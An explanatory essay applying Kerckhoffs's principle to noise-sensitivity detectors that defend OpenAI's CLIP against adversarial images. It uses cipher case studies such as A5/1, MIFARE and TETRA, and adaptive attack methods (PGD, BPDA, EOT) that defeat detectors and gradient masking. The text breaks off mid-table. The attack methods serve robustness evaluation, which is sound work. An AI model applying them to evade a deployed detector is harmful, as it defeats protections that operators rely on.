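# Kerckhoffs's principle and CLIP: would a noise-sensitivity detector survive an attacker who knows it?

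## The principle and the problem

Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography, holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a small secret that its users can change. CLIP is an OpenAI model that matches images with text, and an attacker can make it misclassify a photograph by changing the photograph too slightly for anyone to notice. Some recent defences add random noise to each incoming image, measure how far CLIP's internal representation of the image moves (its drift), and use a threshold to decide whether the image looks attacked. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) introduced one such defence, TTC, in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) then introduced another in *FPT-Noise*, and reported that it raises CLIP's accuracy under a strong set of attacks from 0.07% to 56.86%. The main results in both papers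 don't meet Kerckhoffs's standard, because they assume an attacker who knows CLIP but doesn't know about the defence. Would such a detector survive an attacker who knows that it is there and how it works?

### The cryptographers' rule

Auguste Kerckhoffs was a Dutch cryptographer who taught German in Paris. In *La cryptographie militaire*, published in January 1883, he complained that French professors were recommending ciphers for use in war whose key a moderately experienced codebreaker would find within the hour. He then set six requirements for a cipher that many commanders would share for an unlimited time. The one now called Kerckhoffs's principle is that the system "must not require secrecy" ("Il faut qu'il n'exige pas le secret") and should be able to fall into enemy hands without trouble ("sans inconvénient"). The cipher must also be undecipherable in practice, if not mathematically.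 Its users must be able to remember the key without notes and change it at will. It must suit the telegraph, be portable and usable by one person, and not burden its users with a long list of rules.

Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to refer to the material part of the system, meaning the tables, code dictionaries or machines that people need in order to use it, rather than to the key. He argued that such a system was at risk even without treacherous clerks, because when many people hold it, it can be captured in any engagement that one of them fights. As an example, he described how a Spaniard stole Marshal Suchet's cipher during Napoleon's war in Spain and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lerida. He condemned the French army's code dictionary of the time on these grounds. He thought the ministry should accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring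 countries could copy.

Kerckhoffs also trusted changeable keys less than his modern reputation might suggest. Some officers argued that a weak cipher was good enough because the key could always be changed. Kerckhoffs agreed that the key had to be changeable, but he called this a deceptive advantage that an army should not count on through a long campaign. Until the army changed the key, an enemy who had broken one message could immediately read every other message in the same key.

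Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put the rule in mathematical form in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He defined a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations, one for each possible key, together with the probability of choosing each key. He assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", meaning the family and the probabilities but not the key the sender chose. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has 26! keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, and its secrecy comes entirely from the enemy not knowing which one the sender chose. A system with only one possible key has no secrecy, because the enemy can reverse its only transformation.

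Shannon anticipated the complaint that it is unrealistic to assume the enemy knows the system, since a codebreaker often does not know which system produced a message. He replied that the assumption is pessimistic and therefore safe, and that it is realistic in the long run because "one must expect his system to be found out eventually". He also replied that ignorance of the system can be counted as part of the key. If the enemy cannot tell which of three equally likely types of cipher the sender used, the choice of type adds about 1.6 bits to the key, while the choice among 26! alphabets contributes about 88. A hidden design therefore adds some security, but very little when the enemy can list the likely designs, and the owner cannot replace it every day.

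Computer security took up the same idea in the 1970s. Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) gave the field its principle of "open design". Under this principle, protection should depend on keys or passwords, which people can guard, and never on attackers' ignorance. Separating the keys from the mechanism lets many reviewers examine the mechanism without weakening it, and lets a sceptical user check it before relying on it. They add that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret. Levchenko (2017) reproduces the page in the lecture slides *CSE 127*. The encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* still counts the rule among the main design principles of modern cryptosystems and contrasts it with "security through obscurity".

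Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't require anyone to publish a design. In a footnote, Saltzer and Schroeder recorded a view common among people used to military security: a mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance, but its owner should still keep the design secret, because secrecy makes breaking in harder and especially increases the risk of getting caught. That position is consistent with the principle, which rules out systems that would fail if their design leaked.

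Applying the principle requires deciding what may count as a key. A key is a small secret, chosen at random and easy to replace, on which all of a system's security rests. It can be guarded because it is small. Because it is random, knowing how people choose keys does not reveal the one in use, and replacing it limits the damage if it leaks. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences. They allow a defender to keep a limited amount of information secret if an efficient procedure can generate a new secret after a leak and if an attacker who queries the system cannot extract the secret from its answers. Random numbers that the defence draws afresh for each input are acceptable, provided that the attacker knows the distribution they come from. A single random vector added to every output is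 not, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the output he expected from the output he got.

### CLIP and the attacks on it

OpenAI published CLIP and its weights in 2021 (Radford, Kim and colleagues, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). The model was trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers called an embedding. Training adjusted both encoders on batches of 32,768 pairs so that each image's vector pointed in nearly the same direction as its own text's vector and away from the vectors of the other texts in the batch.

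This makes a classifier out of nothing more than a list of class names, which is what "zero-shot" means: CLIP needs no training examples for the particular classes. The user writes each name into a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", and the text encoder embeds the phrases. The image encoder embeds the picture. For an image vector *u* and a text vector *v*, the cosine similarity is

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖),

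which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. The class with the highest similarity wins. To get probabilities, as *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) sets out, one multiplies each similarity by 100 and applies the softmax function, which raises *e* to each score and divides by the total.

The winning margin can be very small. For example, a photograph of a cat might have a similarity of 0.27 to "a photo of a cat" and 0.26 to "a photo of a dog" (the numbers are invented). The scores are then 27 and 26, and softmax gives "cat" a probability of about 73%. If a small change to the pixels turns the image's vector about half a degree away from the cat phrase and half a degree towards the dog phrase, the similarities become 0.262 and 0.268, and the label changes to "dog", at about 65%. If the attacker changes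 the pixels further, until the similarities are 0.24 and 0.29, the probability of "dog" rises above 99%, and the picture may still look unchanged to a human. With a thousand classes, the attacker has 999 wrong labels to choose from and needs only one to score higher than the right one.

An adversarial image is one that someone has changed slightly, usually imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it. To make the problem well defined, researchers fix an attack budget, the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel. Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 1/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by one level, and a budget of 4/255 by up to four. Carlini and colleagues concede that this is a highly limited picture of real threats, since real attackers need not respect a bound. They defend it as a minimum test, because a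 model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom.

These changes are dangerous because of their direction. When Xing and colleagues added random noise of up to 4/255 to ordinary images, CLIP's average accuracy over 16 datasets barely changed, from 61.51% to 61.61%. Changes a quarter of that size, chosen by an attacker, reduced it to 2.70%.

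The attacker chose them by projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied as the standard attack of its kind. It needs a loss function, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the true label. It also needs the gradient of that loss, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change to each pixel value. The attack then runs as follows:

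1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each value by a small fixed step in whichever direction, up or down, increases the loss.
4. If any value has now strayed further from the original than the budget allows, pull it back to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2, for instance ten times.

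In symbols, with *x*ₜ for the image after *t* rounds, *y* for the true label, *α* for the step size and Π for the pulling back, each round computes

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π( *x*ₜ + *α* · sign(∇ₓ *L*(*x*ₜ, *y*)) ).

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that nearly all the runs ended at about the same loss. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is some evidence that PGD is a serious test, as long as the gradients come from the system the attacker wants to fool.

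PGD still leaves choices to whoever runs it, such as the step size, and a poor choice makes a defence look better than it is. AutoAttack, described in Croce and Hein's *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), removes these choices. It runs two self-tuning versions of PGD and two other kinds of attack, FAB and Square Attack, all with fixed settings. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it, because attacks with similar success rates can succeed on different images. AutoAttack is now commonly used to compare defences. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a public leaderboard, RobustBench, that used it to score more than 120 defence models.

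Such a test measures clean accuracy, the share of untouched images that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy, the share it classifies correctly under attack. Deng and colleagues found that CLIP without any defence has a clean accuracy of about 61% over the 16 datasets, which AutoAttack cuts to a robust accuracy of 0.07% at a budget of 1/255. Accuracy falls sharply even on easy datasets such as STL10, a set of everyday objects in ten classes. CLIP classifies 96.40% of its clean images correctly, 11% after ten steps of PGD, and none after AutoAttack.

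### Two attackers

TTC and FPT-Noise are both test-time defences: they act on each image when the model is used and don't change its trained weights. The static model is CLIP with the defence switched off. The model an attacker studies can therefore differ from the system that processes the attacker's image. Contrary to Kerckhoffs's principle, both papers assume that the attacker knows the static model but not the defence. Xing and colleagues give the attacker full access to CLIP's weights and gradients, "but not to the test-time operations made by the end user". Deng and colleagues assume attackers who are "unaware of any Test-Time defense operations".

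An uninformed attacker knows the model's weights but not that anyone has added a defence. An informed attacker knows the whole defence, except any key and any random numbers that the defence has not yet drawn.

| | Uninformed attacker | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Knows CLIP's weights and gradients | yes | yes |
| Knows that a test-time defence is running | no | yes |
| Knows its noise settings, its threshold and what it does next | no | yes |
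| Knows the key, if there is one | no | no |
| Knows the random numbers it will draw for the next image | no | no |

The term "white-box" obscures whether an attacker knows about the defence. Researchers call an attack white-box when the attacker can see inside the model, which includes attacks on static CLIP. Carlini and colleagues use the term for full knowledge of the underlying system, including the defence, so an attacker who doesn't know about the defence does not qualify.

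The two attackers also solve different problems. Let *f* be CLIP, *δ* the change to the image, and *D*(*x*; *r*) the defence's output for an image *x* when it draws the random numbers *r*. The uninformed attacker looks for the *δ* within the budget that maximises *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), but the defended system computes *f*(*D*(*x* + *δ*; *r*)). The informed attacker maximises the loss of the defended system, averaged over the possible draws of *r*. Because both attackers search the same set of small changes, an ideal informed attacker can always use the uninformed attacker's image, and so does at least as well on average. Robust accuracy measured against an uninformed attacker is therefore only an upper bound on the figure that matters, which is accuracy against an ideal informed attacker, and estimating the gap requires a test with an informed attacker.

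AutoAttack is a stronger attack, but running it against the static model is still an uninformed attack, because none of its four components has any information about the noise or the threshold. An adaptive attack, designed against a particular defence by someone who knows how it works, may be much cruder than AutoAttack and still do more damage. Carlini and colleagues therefore call the test against adaptive attackers the most important part of any paper that proposes a defence. They see "no justification" for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, and regard resistance to one as a bare minimum that is no evidence of resistance to further attacks. Nicholas Carlini had used such an attacker in a 2017 paper with David Wagner to show that some defences failed even against it, but he and his colleagues ask readers of the guide to stop citing that paper as a precedent.

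Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) allows a defender to hold back some things, which may include the model's architecture and weights, the training algorithm and data, the randomness at test time, and query access. A compelling test should at least grant the architecture, the training algorithm and queries. By this measure the CLIP papers are generous to the uninformed attacker, who also gets the weights. But they hide the procedure around the model, which is close to the reverse of what Kerckhoffs asked for. A cipher may hide its key but must assume that the enemy has the machine. In the CLIP defences, the hidden procedure corresponds to the machine, and neither paper designates any part of its defence as a key. The fresh noise drawn for each image is a legitimate secret by the standard of Carlini and colleagues, and even the informed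 attacker doesn't get it. The threshold and the rule that sets the noise strength, however, stay the same from one image to the next.

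## Secret ciphers that were reconstructed: GSM, MIFARE Classic and TETRA

Locksmiths were arguing about whether to keep lock mechanisms secret thirty years before Kerckhoffs wrote. During the Great Exhibition of 1851 in London, the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs took about 25 minutes to open a Chubb "detector" lock, which jammed if anyone lifted one of its levers too high. He then spent 51 hours over 16 days opening a Bramah lock that had stood for decades in its maker's shop window, with an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could pick it. Some people complained that he was teaching burglars to pick locks. A treatise on locks of 1853, which Charles Tomlinson edited from Hobbs's material, replied that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and already knew more than such a book could teach them, so honest owners needed to know about a lock's weaknesses too.

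That reply depends on rogues finding out for themselves. Three ciphers from the late twentieth century provide some evidence on whether they do, because companies and standards bodies kept the designs secret while millions of people had devices containing them. In the table, the effective key is the number of key bits an attacker has to guess, which can be smaller than the key's full length.

| Cipher | Used in | In service or standardised | Exact design public | Nominal key | Effective key |
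|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5/1 | GSM phones | 1991 | 1999 | 64 bits | 54 bits |
| Crypto-1 | MIFARE Classic cards | 1994 | 2008 | 48 bits | 48 bits |
| TEA1 | TETRA radios | 1995 | 2023 | 80 bits | 32 bits |

### A5/1 in GSM phones

A5/1 encrypted calls on the radio link between a GSM phone and the network. About 130 million customers in Europe relied on it in 2000, and another 100 million elsewhere used a weaker version, A5/2, according to Biryukov, Shamir and Wagner (2000) in *Real Time Cryptanalysis of A5/1 on a PC*. An approximate description of A5/1 leaked in 1994. In 1999 Marc Briceno recovered the exact design of both ciphers from an ordinary GSM phone. That year, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner announced an attack on A5/2 that needed about 65,000 steps.

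Briceno also found that every version of A5/1 in use set 10 of the 64 key bits to zero. That left 2⁵⁴ possible keys instead of 2⁶⁴, about a thousand times fewer. A PC testing ten million keys a second would still have needed 57 years to try them all. Biryukov and colleagues found a much faster attack, which works even when all 64 bits are in use.

A5/1's state is the 64 bits held in its three registers, and it determines all the output that follows. An attacker can therefore compute a large table of states and their outputs in advance, then search an intercepted call for an output in the table. A match becomes likely once the number of stored states times the number of states that occur during the call reaches about 2⁶⁴. Biryukov and colleagues estimated that a PC's hard disks could hold about 2³⁵ states and that a two-minute call would supply about 2²². The product is 2⁵⁷, about a hundredth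 of what is needed.

They closed the gap by storing states that were unusually likely to occur and whose output starts with one chosen 16-bit pattern. With a well-designed cipher, an attacker would have to generate and discard about 65,000 states for each one that produces the pattern. In A5/1, for about 16 steps, the bits that decide which registers move next are separate from the bits that determine the output, so an attacker can set the two groups independently and produce the useful states directly. The phone also reloads the registers from the key for every 4.6-millisecond frame of the call, so the attacker has few steps to undo to get from a matching state back to the key.

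After one preparatory computation of up to 2⁴⁸ steps, shared among many PCs, the attack needed two minutes of the cipher's output and about one second on a single PC. A variant needed two seconds of output and several minutes of computing. Biryukov and colleagues ran both attacks but ran only a sample of the preparatory computation. They assumed the attacker already had some of the cipher's output, for instance from guessing part of a conversation. Eight years later, *A Real-World Attack Breaking A5/1 within Hours* (Gendrullis, Novotny and Rupp, 2008) described an attack that needed only 64 bits of output. Their special-purpose machine, COPACOBANA, recovered the cipher's internal state in about seven hours on average.

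The shortcut depends on exactly which bits the cipher reads at each step, and the 1994 leak described the cipher only approximately. Secrecy about the details probably delayed the attack by a few years.

### Crypto-1 in MIFARE Classic cards

MIFARE Classic is a contactless card from the chipmaker NXP. According to *Mifare Cipher Exposed* (UVA Security Research Group, 2008), London used it for Oyster travel cards and the Dutch government planned to use it for a national travel card. The cards hid their cipher, Crypto-1, in a chip's wiring instead of in software. *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag* (Nohl, Evans and colleagues) explains that people commonly thought it too expensive to recover a design from hardware alone.

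Reconstructing the cipher from the chip turned out to be cheap. In slides for Black Hat Japan, a security conference, Nohl (2008) lists acetone and fuming nitric acid for freeing the chip from its plastic, but notes that one can also simply buy blank chips. The next step was to polish the chip down, by machine or with sandpaper "on your kitchen table", and photograph it through a simple optical microscope. Nohl, working with Starbug and Henryk Plötz of the Chaos Computer Club, then used mostly automated image analysis to identify the logic gates and reconstruct the cipher. They announced the result on 28 December 2007.

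A group at Radboud University in the Netherlands reconstructed Crypto-1 by a different route, using a home-made card emulator called Ghost. NXP asked a Dutch court to stop the group from publishing, and in July 2008 the judge refused. The group's page, *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic*, presents the episode as another demonstration of Kerckhoffs's principle.

The specifications openly stated the 48-bit key length, which Nohl thought suggested "mediocre security at best". But an attacker can't search even a short key without knowing the algorithm, so secrecy had given real protection. In slides for the American Black Hat conference, Nohl (2008) estimated that once the algorithm was known, a $100,000 cluster of programmable chips could try every key in 50 minutes. An algebraic attack, which writes the cipher as a system of equations and solves them for the key, took 30 seconds on a PC. The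 cards also generated predictable random numbers, which let an attacker replay old exchanges, but the algebraic attack worked even with good random numbers. A longer key would have defeated the 50-minute search but would not have repaired a cipher simple enough to solve as equations.

### TEA1 in TETRA radios

TETRA is the radio standard of most European police forces, and of many ports, railways and electricity companies. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published most of it in the 1990s but did not publish the ciphers. Manufacturers could see them only after signing a non-disclosure agreement and promising to build in protection against reverse engineering. The ciphers stayed secret for more than two decades, until Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels described in *All cops are broadcasting* (2023) how they had extracted three of the four original ciphers from a Motorola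 radio that anyone could buy.

The radio's firmware contained the ciphers in encrypted form. A bug in its command interface let the researchers run their own code on the main processor. Nobody had configured the memory protection between that processor and the signal processor beside it, so they could also overwrite the signal processor's program. The ciphers still ran inside a protected area, and decrypting them required a key for AES, the public standard cipher. To recover that key, the researchers removed part of AES's lookup table from the processor's fast memory, fed in chosen data, and measured which inputs took slightly longer to decrypt. Each slow input revealed something about the key. The key leaked through the device that held it, and publishing the design of AES had neither caused nor prevented that.

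TEA1 accepts an 80-bit key but compresses it to 32 bits, so its output depends only on those 32 bits and on frame numbers that the network broadcasts openly. Meijer and colleagues could check a guessed key without knowing what anyone had said, because TETRA networks repeat some messages at fixed intervals and the right key decrypts all the repeats to the same text. An ordinary graphics card, a GTX 1080, tested every 32-bit value in about 52 seconds. Recovering the full 80-bit key, which unlocks the whole network instead of one channel, took about 7 minutes. An eavesdropper can do this without transmitting anything, even with recordings made years earlier.

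To see what the missing 48 bits are worth, take the speed that Tezcan and Leander (2025) measured in *GPU Assisted Brute Force Cryptanalysis of GPRS, GSM, RFID, and TETRA*. One RTX 4090 graphics card tests about 28 billion keys a second for TEA3, a sister cipher that uses its whole 80-bit key. If it tested TEA1 keys at the same rate, the two searches would compare as follows:

32 bits: 2³² ≈ 4.3 billion keys ÷ 28 billion per second ≈ 0.15 seconds

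80 bits: 2⁸⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ keys ÷ 28 billion per second ≈ 4.3 × 10¹³ seconds ≈ 1.4 million years

Buyers of TEA1 radios thought they were getting the second line.

The compression was deliberate. Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, told the journalist Kim Zetter in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* that the designers had weakened the key to satisfy export controls, that they had help from "some government authorities", and that 32 bits was probably enough 25 years ago. Midnight Blue, the researchers' company, answered such claims by running the attack on a consumer laptop from 1998. Alich, Askeland and colleagues also object in *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* that if export rules called for a 32-bit key, ETSI could have openly specified one.

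In 2023 Meijer and colleagues had recommended adding a second layer of end-to-end encryption, but warned that they couldn't vouch for the products that provide it, because those were secret too. They later extracted the design of one from a Sepura radio, after someone had scammed them over a Motorola device, according to the programme of the hacker camp WHY2025 (2025). One variant used AES with the effective key cut from 128 bits to 56. Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* adds that an attacker who doesn't know the key can insert speech into an encrypted call, and that the recipients cannot distinguish it from genuine speech. The researchers presented these findings at Black Hat in August 2025. By then they had also found that the official fix for one of the 2023 flaws was insufficient, according to The Hacker News' *Radio Encryption Flaws* (2025).

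### How AES was chosen

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), by contrast, chose AES in public. In 1997 it invited cryptographers anywhere to propose a replacement for DES, the ageing American standard, on condition that they publish and explain the complete design. By August 1998 it had 15 candidates, and it invited anyone to attack them.

The attackers were experts, and many had a motive because they had entered ciphers of their own. Cryptographers found weaknesses in MAGENTA, Deutsche Telekom's entry, at the conference where its designers presented it. Vincent Rijmen and Lars Knudsen, who were on different rival teams, broke LOKI97. David Wagner, Niels Ferguson and Bruce Schneier broke FROG. NIST reduced the field to five in August 1999 and, after another year of attacks, chose Rijndael, by Joan Daemen and Rijmen, in October 2000.

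Rijndael's survival under published attacks gave people a measure of its security, though not proof of it. Buyers of TEA1 radios had nothing comparable. The 128-bit version of Rijndael scrambles its input in ten rounds. After two years, the best published attacks had broken seven, and they needed far more resources than any real attacker had. In 2011 Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger found an attack on all ten rounds, but it was less than four times faster than trying every key. Tezcan and Leander's measurements show that an RTX 4090 tests AES keys almost as fast as TEA3 keys. At that rate it would take about 4 × 10²⁰ years to try all 2¹²⁸ keys, so a fourfold speedup makes no practical difference.

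ETSI's committee had planned to keep a new generation of TETRA ciphers secret too, on the strong recommendation of governments, but in October 2023 it agreed unanimously to publish all the TETRA ciphers, old and new. The announcement, ETSI (2023), cites AES as an example and explains that public scrutiny lets people find flaws before a cipher is in wide use. Some of the published ciphers are still weak, but users such as railway companies can now look up the weaknesses. Alich and colleagues note that one of the new ciphers, TEA7, takes a 192-bit key but has an effective strength of 56 bits.

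### What secrecy can buy

Murgatroyd told Zetter that obscurity is "also a way of maintaining security", and his argument had some merit. He knew of no attack on a TETRA network in 25 years. He said British police added end-to-end encryption on top of TEA2, the cipher reserved for European emergency services, so they didn't depend on any single layer. If attackers must spend a year recovering a secret design with a microscope or a soldering iron before they can look for weaknesses in it, some will give up, and the owner gains time to replace the system.

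Peter Swire, an American law professor, worked out in 2004 when this kind of argument holds. He began with two sayings that both sound right, "no security through obscurity" and "loose lips sink ships". Disclosure helps attackers, but it also helps defenders find and fix faults, so secrecy improves security only when the first effect is larger. Swire's example of a good secret is a pit covered with leaves. The first attackers fall in, and after that everyone walks round it. Secrecy therefore helps most when attacks are few, attackers learn little from each attempt and don't talk to one another, and the defender can change the defence between attempts.

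A mass-produced radio is poorly suited to keeping a cipher secret. An attacker can buy one, test it for a year without anyone noticing, and then tell everybody else what they found. The defender can't easily change the cipher in response. Meijer and colleagues point out that a network can change ciphers only by updating or replacing every device on it, and that TEA1 can't be fixed without making old radios useless.

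Military ciphers can come closer to meeting Swire's conditions, because armies use fewer machines and guard them. Experts may also examine these ciphers seriously in secret. The US National Security Agency secretly designed a cipher called Skipjack, with an 80-bit key, and in 1993 five outside cryptographers reviewed it but were not free to publish the design. The government declassified it in 1998. Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir soon found an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds, but they did not break the full cipher. NIST has since dropped Skipjack from its standards because an 80-bit key is now too short.

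The dates in the table show when the public learned the designs of the three commercial ciphers, not how long secrecy delayed attackers. An intelligence agency or a criminal group may have had the designs long before. During their work, Meijer and colleagues learned that researchers at Ruhr University Bochum had already received TEA1 and TEA2 from an anonymous source, had seen the same weakness, and did not intend to publish. Murgatroyd's clean record is also poor evidence, because eavesdropping on TEA1 leaves no trace. He agreed when Zetter remarked that an intelligence agency wouldn't announce that it was eavesdropping.

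### Leaked designs and weak designs

These cases support two claims, which people usually treat as one although either can be true without the other. The first is that secret designs leak, and the second is that designs no outsider has examined tend to be weak.

There is strong evidence that secret ciphers leak, at least when they are used in devices on general sale. A description of A5/1 leaked, and researchers later extracted the cipher from a phone. Researchers recovered Crypto-1 by examining a chip under a microscope, and they got TEA1 from both an anonymous source and a radio. But a leak does no harm if security never depended on the secret, and TEA3 is a fairly good example. ETSI kept it secret for as long as TEA1, and the same researchers extracted it from the same kind of radio. Alich and colleagues found some odd choices in its design. One internal table gives the same output for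 two different inputs, and the 80-bit key register splits into two 40-bit halves, so its contents repeat after about 2⁴⁰ steps instead of a possible 2⁸⁰. This would allow an attack on about three-quarters of all keys if another input to the cipher were 32 bits long, but that input is 29 bits long, and they could not break TEA3.

Honest mistakes are better evidence for the claim about weakness than TEA1's short key, which its designers chose on purpose and which secrecy hid from customers. A5/1's badly placed bits are one such mistake. Another is a flaw that Meijer and colleagues rated as critical and that affects TETRA whichever cipher is in use. The radios accept the network's broadcast of the time without checking who sent it, so an attacker can set a radio's clock back and make it encrypt a new message with the same stream of bits as an old one. Anyone who knows part of the new message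 can then read the corresponding part of the old one. That flaw was in the published part of the standard, but Meijer and colleagues suspect that the secrecy around the ciphers had discouraged people from examining that part.

The broken ciphers in GSM, MIFARE Classic and TETRA don't show how often secret designs are weak, because researchers choose promising targets, and a secret cipher that nobody has reconstructed doesn't appear in the literature. Publication doesn't make a design strong either. MAGENTA, LOKI97 and FROG were broken even though they were as open as Rijndael, but this happened before anyone relied on them to protect phone calls.

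Xing and colleagues published how TTC works, and Deng and colleagues did the same for FPT-Noise, so leaks are hardly a concern for these CLIP defences. Like the AES candidates in August 1998, both designs are public and open to analysis.

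## Image defences broken by adaptive attacks, 2017 to 2022

Publishing a design only helps if somebody then attacks it. Machine-learning researchers usually publish their defences. In four studies between 2017 and 2022, researchers attacked 41 of these defences, all but one built for images. In 39 cases they got past the defence or showed that it was weaker than its designers had reported. The two that held up both used adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial images.

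### Ten detectors

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from the first seven papers that proposed ways to detect adversarial images. They used two standard sets of small images, MNIST (70,000 handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (60,000 colour photographs in ten classes). They looked for the smallest change that would get an image past each detector, without fixing an attack budget, so a good detector would force the attacker to make larger changes.

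Each of the ten detectors faced an uninformed attacker and an informed one. Where it was useful, the tests included a third attacker, who knew how the designers had trained the detector but didn't have its weights. Six of the ten did much worse than their designers believed even against the uninformed attacker, who used a stronger attack than the designers had tried. Against the informed attacker, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images of digits.

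One team retrained a digit classifier with an extra class for adversarial images. The retrained network caught 98.5% of the uninformed attacker's images. The informed attacker attacked it directly and succeeded every time, with changes only 10% larger than before. The attacker without the weights trained a copy on different data and fooled the real network with 98% of the resulting images. The changes were about 4% larger than the same attack needed against an undefended network, so hiding the detector's weights gave almost no protection.

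Another detector relied on an apparent statistical difference between adversarial and real digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to pixels at the edges of the images. These pixels are blank in nearly every MNIST image, but standard attacks happened to change them. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10.

The detector most like the CLIP defences measured how sensitive the model was to randomness. It ran each image through the network about 30 times, switching off a different random set of neurons each time, and flagged the image if the outputs varied by more than a threshold. On CIFAR-10 it caught 95% of the images from an attacker who didn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner first tried to beat it by combining the classifier and the detector in a single loss function, but it still caught 60% of their images because its measurement varied over too wide a range for gradient descent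 to use.

Carlini and Wagner then left both the detector's measurement and its threshold out of the loss. They drew a set of networks, each with different neurons switched off, and searched for one change that would make all of them give the same wrong label. When the networks agree, their outputs hardly vary and the detector has nothing to flag. This worked on 98% of images. The randomness did force the attacker to make changes about five times larger on CIFAR-10, although a person still couldn't see them. They considered this defence the only one of the ten they had not completely broken.

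### Gradient masking

A defence can stop PGD either by reducing the number of adversarial images within the attack budget or by spoiling the gradients that PGD uses to find them. The second method, gradient masking, leaves the images in place, so it gives little protection against an informed attacker, who can look for them in other ways.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner measured how common gradient masking was in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined all nine papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access but offered no mathematical proof. One of the nine proposed a detection method rather than a full defence. Seven relied on masked gradients, and they broke six of those completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set on the attacker. Because they examined every eligible paper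 rather than choosing promising targets, as the researchers who broke the phone and radio ciphers did, seven out of nine is a fair estimate of how often such defences failed at the time.

They found three causes of gradient masking. Some defences contain a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. Others contain a random step, so the gradient changes from one run to the next. Still others pass the image through such a long chain of computations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control.

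### Replacing a step that has no gradient

Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32, to wipe out small changes. Values of 100 and 101 both become 96, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero and gives PGD no direction to move in. But an attacker can still get small changes through. Raising a pixel from 111 to 113 changes its rounded value from 96 to 128, so the rounding turns a change of 2 into a change of 32.

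Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA, gets round the missing gradient. The attacker runs the image through the real defence, including the rounding, but computes the gradient as if the rounding step had returned its input unchanged. If *g* is the defence's processing step and *f* is the classifier, the approximation at an image *x̂* is

∇ₓ *f*(*g*(*x*)) at *x* = *x̂*  ≈  ∇ₓ *f*(*x*) at *x* = *g*(*x̂*).

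This works when *g*(*x*) is close to *x*, as it is for most steps meant to clean up an image. For other steps, the attacker substitutes a smooth function that behaves similarly. The resulting gradients usually point in a useful direction, but they are slightly wrong, so the attack needs more iterations.

Thermometer encoding, an ICLR defence, replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Its designers reported 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce accuracy to 0% at that budget and 1% at half of it. The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80%, which BPDA reduced to 30%. Adversarial training alone gives about 50%, so adding the encoding made the model weaker. The designers had trained the model on images from an attack that the encoding already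 blocked, so it hadn't learned to resist a stronger attack.

### Averaging over the noise

A random defence poses a different problem. The attacker can compute the gradient for one draw of the random numbers, but the defence will use another draw on the finished image. Expectation over Transformation, or EOT, deals with this by attacking the average. If *t* is the random transformation, *L* the loss and *y* the true label, the attacker makes *n* draws of his own and computes

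∇ₓ E[*L*(*f*(*t*(*x*)), *y*)] ≈ (1/*n*) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ *L*(*f*(*tᵢ*(*x*)), *y*).

This requires only the distribution of the random numbers, which an informed attacker knows.

A small example with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose that raising one pixel by one level increases the loss by 1 on average. The defence's noise makes the measured gradient vary around 1 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. PGD only uses the gradient's sign, so what matters is how often the sign is right. Averaging *n* draws divides the standard deviation by √*n*:

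| Draws averaged | Standard deviation of the average | Chance of the right sign | Net progress per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 58% | 16% |
| 25 | 1 | 84% | 68% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 98% | 95% |

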